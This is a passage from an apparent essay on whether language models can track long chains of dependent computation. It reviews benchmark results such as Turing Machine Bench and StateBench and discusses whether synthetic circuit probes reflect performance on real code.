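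The simplest test from Mirtaheri and colleagues gives the model a shuffled list of the connections in two separate paths, and asks which of two endpoints is on the same path as a given starting point. If the model can look up only one point's neighbours at a time, the number of look-ups it needs is proportional to the path's length. With fewer look-ups than about half that length, its accuracy is exactly 50%. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that reasoning models needed a minimum budget of written reasoning on this task, and that voting across several answers didn't help below that budget. However, a solver that performs many look-ups at once can double its reach each round, as in pointer following, so the path's length is not the task's sequential depth.

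Training can also considerably change results in the written condition. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its steps like a Turing machine, one small operation at a time, and to copy the values it needs before using them. The training examples for adding large numbers were all short. Accuracy was 97.0% on new short problems, 92.5% on medium ones and 86.5% on long ones. Two earlier training methods reached 24% and 35% on the long ones. The network's depth was the same before and after training, so training can often fix a steep fall in accuracy in the written condition.

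### What existing probes have found

The clearest evidence that depth matters comes from small networks trained for a single task. Li and colleagues trained transformers with few layers on modular addition, permutations of five objects, repeated squaring and random circuits. One group of models learned to write the intermediate results before the answer. A second group learned to predict the same results at the matching input positions, but could not use them as written steps. The second group controls for the possibility that written steps help only because they give the model more information to learn from.

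On permutations, the models without written steps were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five positions, while the models with written steps did well. The models with written steps also did well at moderate lengths on modular addition, which is in TC0. These results match the theory's predictions. They also fit Liu, Ash and colleagues' successes on the same permutation task, since they used up to 16 layers and found that the harder machines needed deeper networks.

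The repeated-squaring result is less informative. Li and colleagues used prime moduli below 1,000, and they acknowledge that their version doesn't exactly meet the conditions of the hardness assumption. With a prime modulus, the task has a closed form, like `f` without the `+ 1`. The networks without written steps still did poorly on it, which shows that a network can fail on a shallow task because it hasn't learned the shortcut.

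Most tests of off-the-shelf language models let them write out their steps. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced Turing Machine Bench, which uses tag systems. A tag system has a queue of letters and one rule for each letter. At every step, it reads the first letter, adds the letters from that letter's rule to the end of the queue, and deletes the queue's first two letters. In one of the paper's examples, the queue is BAEEC, and the rules for B and E each add a D.

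| Step | Letter read | Letters added | New queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | D | EECD |
| 2 | E | D | CDD |
| 3 | C | EEEDD | DEEEDD |

For each of 100 randomly generated systems, models had to write out the queue after each of 30 steps, or fewer if the system stopped early. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 94 systems without an error, Grok 3 Beta 86, DeepSeek-V3 82, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 69, GPT-4.1 26 and o3-mini 7. Oddly, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 completed only 45, fewer than DeepSeek-V3. The default limit of 16,384 tokens may have cut off some of R1's replies.

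Wu and colleagues then let Gemini continue for up to 1,000 steps on ten systems. Its first error came at step 16 in the worst run and step 683 in the best. A 94% success rate over 30 steps corresponds to an error rate of about 0.2% per step, or a horizon length of about 340 steps. The long runs therefore look roughly consistent with a constant error rate. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the eventual failures to the statistical nature of models that generate one token at a time. That doesn't follow, because a lower error rate would delay the failures without changing how the model generates text.

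Tag systems can simulate any Turing machine, and Cook's construction does so in polynomial time, which makes their prediction problem P-complete. The random systems in Turing Machine Bench are probably still shallow. In the example, the first three steps read B, E and C, which were all in the starting queue, so a parallel solver could apply all three rules at once. One round can process everything in the current queue. If the rules add three letters on average, each round makes the queue about 1.5 times as long, so 30 steps take about 5 rounds and 1,000 steps take about 13. The benchmark is a good test of following rules reliably, but its step count is a poor measure of depth.

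Two papers from November 2026 tested newer models. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* used documents with 1,000 room swaps, a version of the problem of composing permutations of five objects. By reasoning alone, three of the ten models solved all five documents, and five models solved at most one. The best models can evidently track a thousand dependent events in writing at least some of the time. Five documents are too few to show that they do so reliably, since a model that succeeded 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of solving all five.

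*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, which has four levels of difficulty. At the first level, a program assigns each variable only once. At the second, later assignments can overwrite earlier ones. At the third, called soluble, new values can depend on old ones in ways that exclude the hardest permutation groups. The fourth allows any finite-state tracking, including permutations of five objects. None of the off-the-shelf models, including closed frontier models, robustly solved even the third level.

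A likely explanation for that failure is that the models haven't learned methods that still work on long inputs. It shouldn't be attributed to missing depth, because the third level excludes exactly the groups that make Barrington's construction work, and Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that transformers with a constant number of layers can track all such states. The depth needed can depend on the size of the state, but it doesn't grow with the length of the input.

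### Are these programs too unlike real code?

Software developers don't normally write programs like `g3_5 = 1 ^ (g2_0 & g2_7)`. Real code has meaningful names, familiar libraries and a purpose, which help a reader predict what it does. A model might do badly on 240 lines of gates and still be excellent at reviewing a payment system, or the reverse.

The comparison between shapes controls for unfamiliar code. The 60 × 4 and 8 × 30 circuits use the same operations, the same style of names and almost the same number of lines, so if a model does well on the first and fails on the second, unfamiliarity can't be the reason. Strange notation needn't be an obstacle either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently well on Turing Machine Bench whether the symbols were Roman letters, digits, Greek letters or characters such as `@` and `%`. A model also can't have memorised the answers to new circuits,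 as it might have with familiar code.

Deep chains occur in ordinary programs too. A checksum, a random-number generator or a physical simulation repeatedly updates a large state. Pollard's rho, a standard method for factoring numbers, is built around repeatedly computing `x * x + 1` and taking a remainder. A designer can also make a probe look more natural without losing control of its structure. The permutation test in *Debugging code world models* consists of executable assignments to five variables, and the room-swap documents present the same task as a series of events.

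Wu and colleagues offer weak evidence that probes predict performance on realistic tasks. Across 12 models, the pass rate on Turing Machine Bench correlated at 0.88 with the average score on three mathematics and science benchmarks. But stronger models tend to do better on almost everything, and none of the three benchmarks involves predicting what code does. A more convincing study would compare models with similar scores on short programs and check whether the probe predicts which do better on real programs with long critical paths.

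The objection does limit what a probe score means. A probe measures one ability under favourable conditions, so anyone who wants to know how well a model predicts the output of a company's code still has to test it on that code. But if the model fails there, the cause could be an unfamiliar library, a large number or a long chain of steps, and a probe can help identify which.
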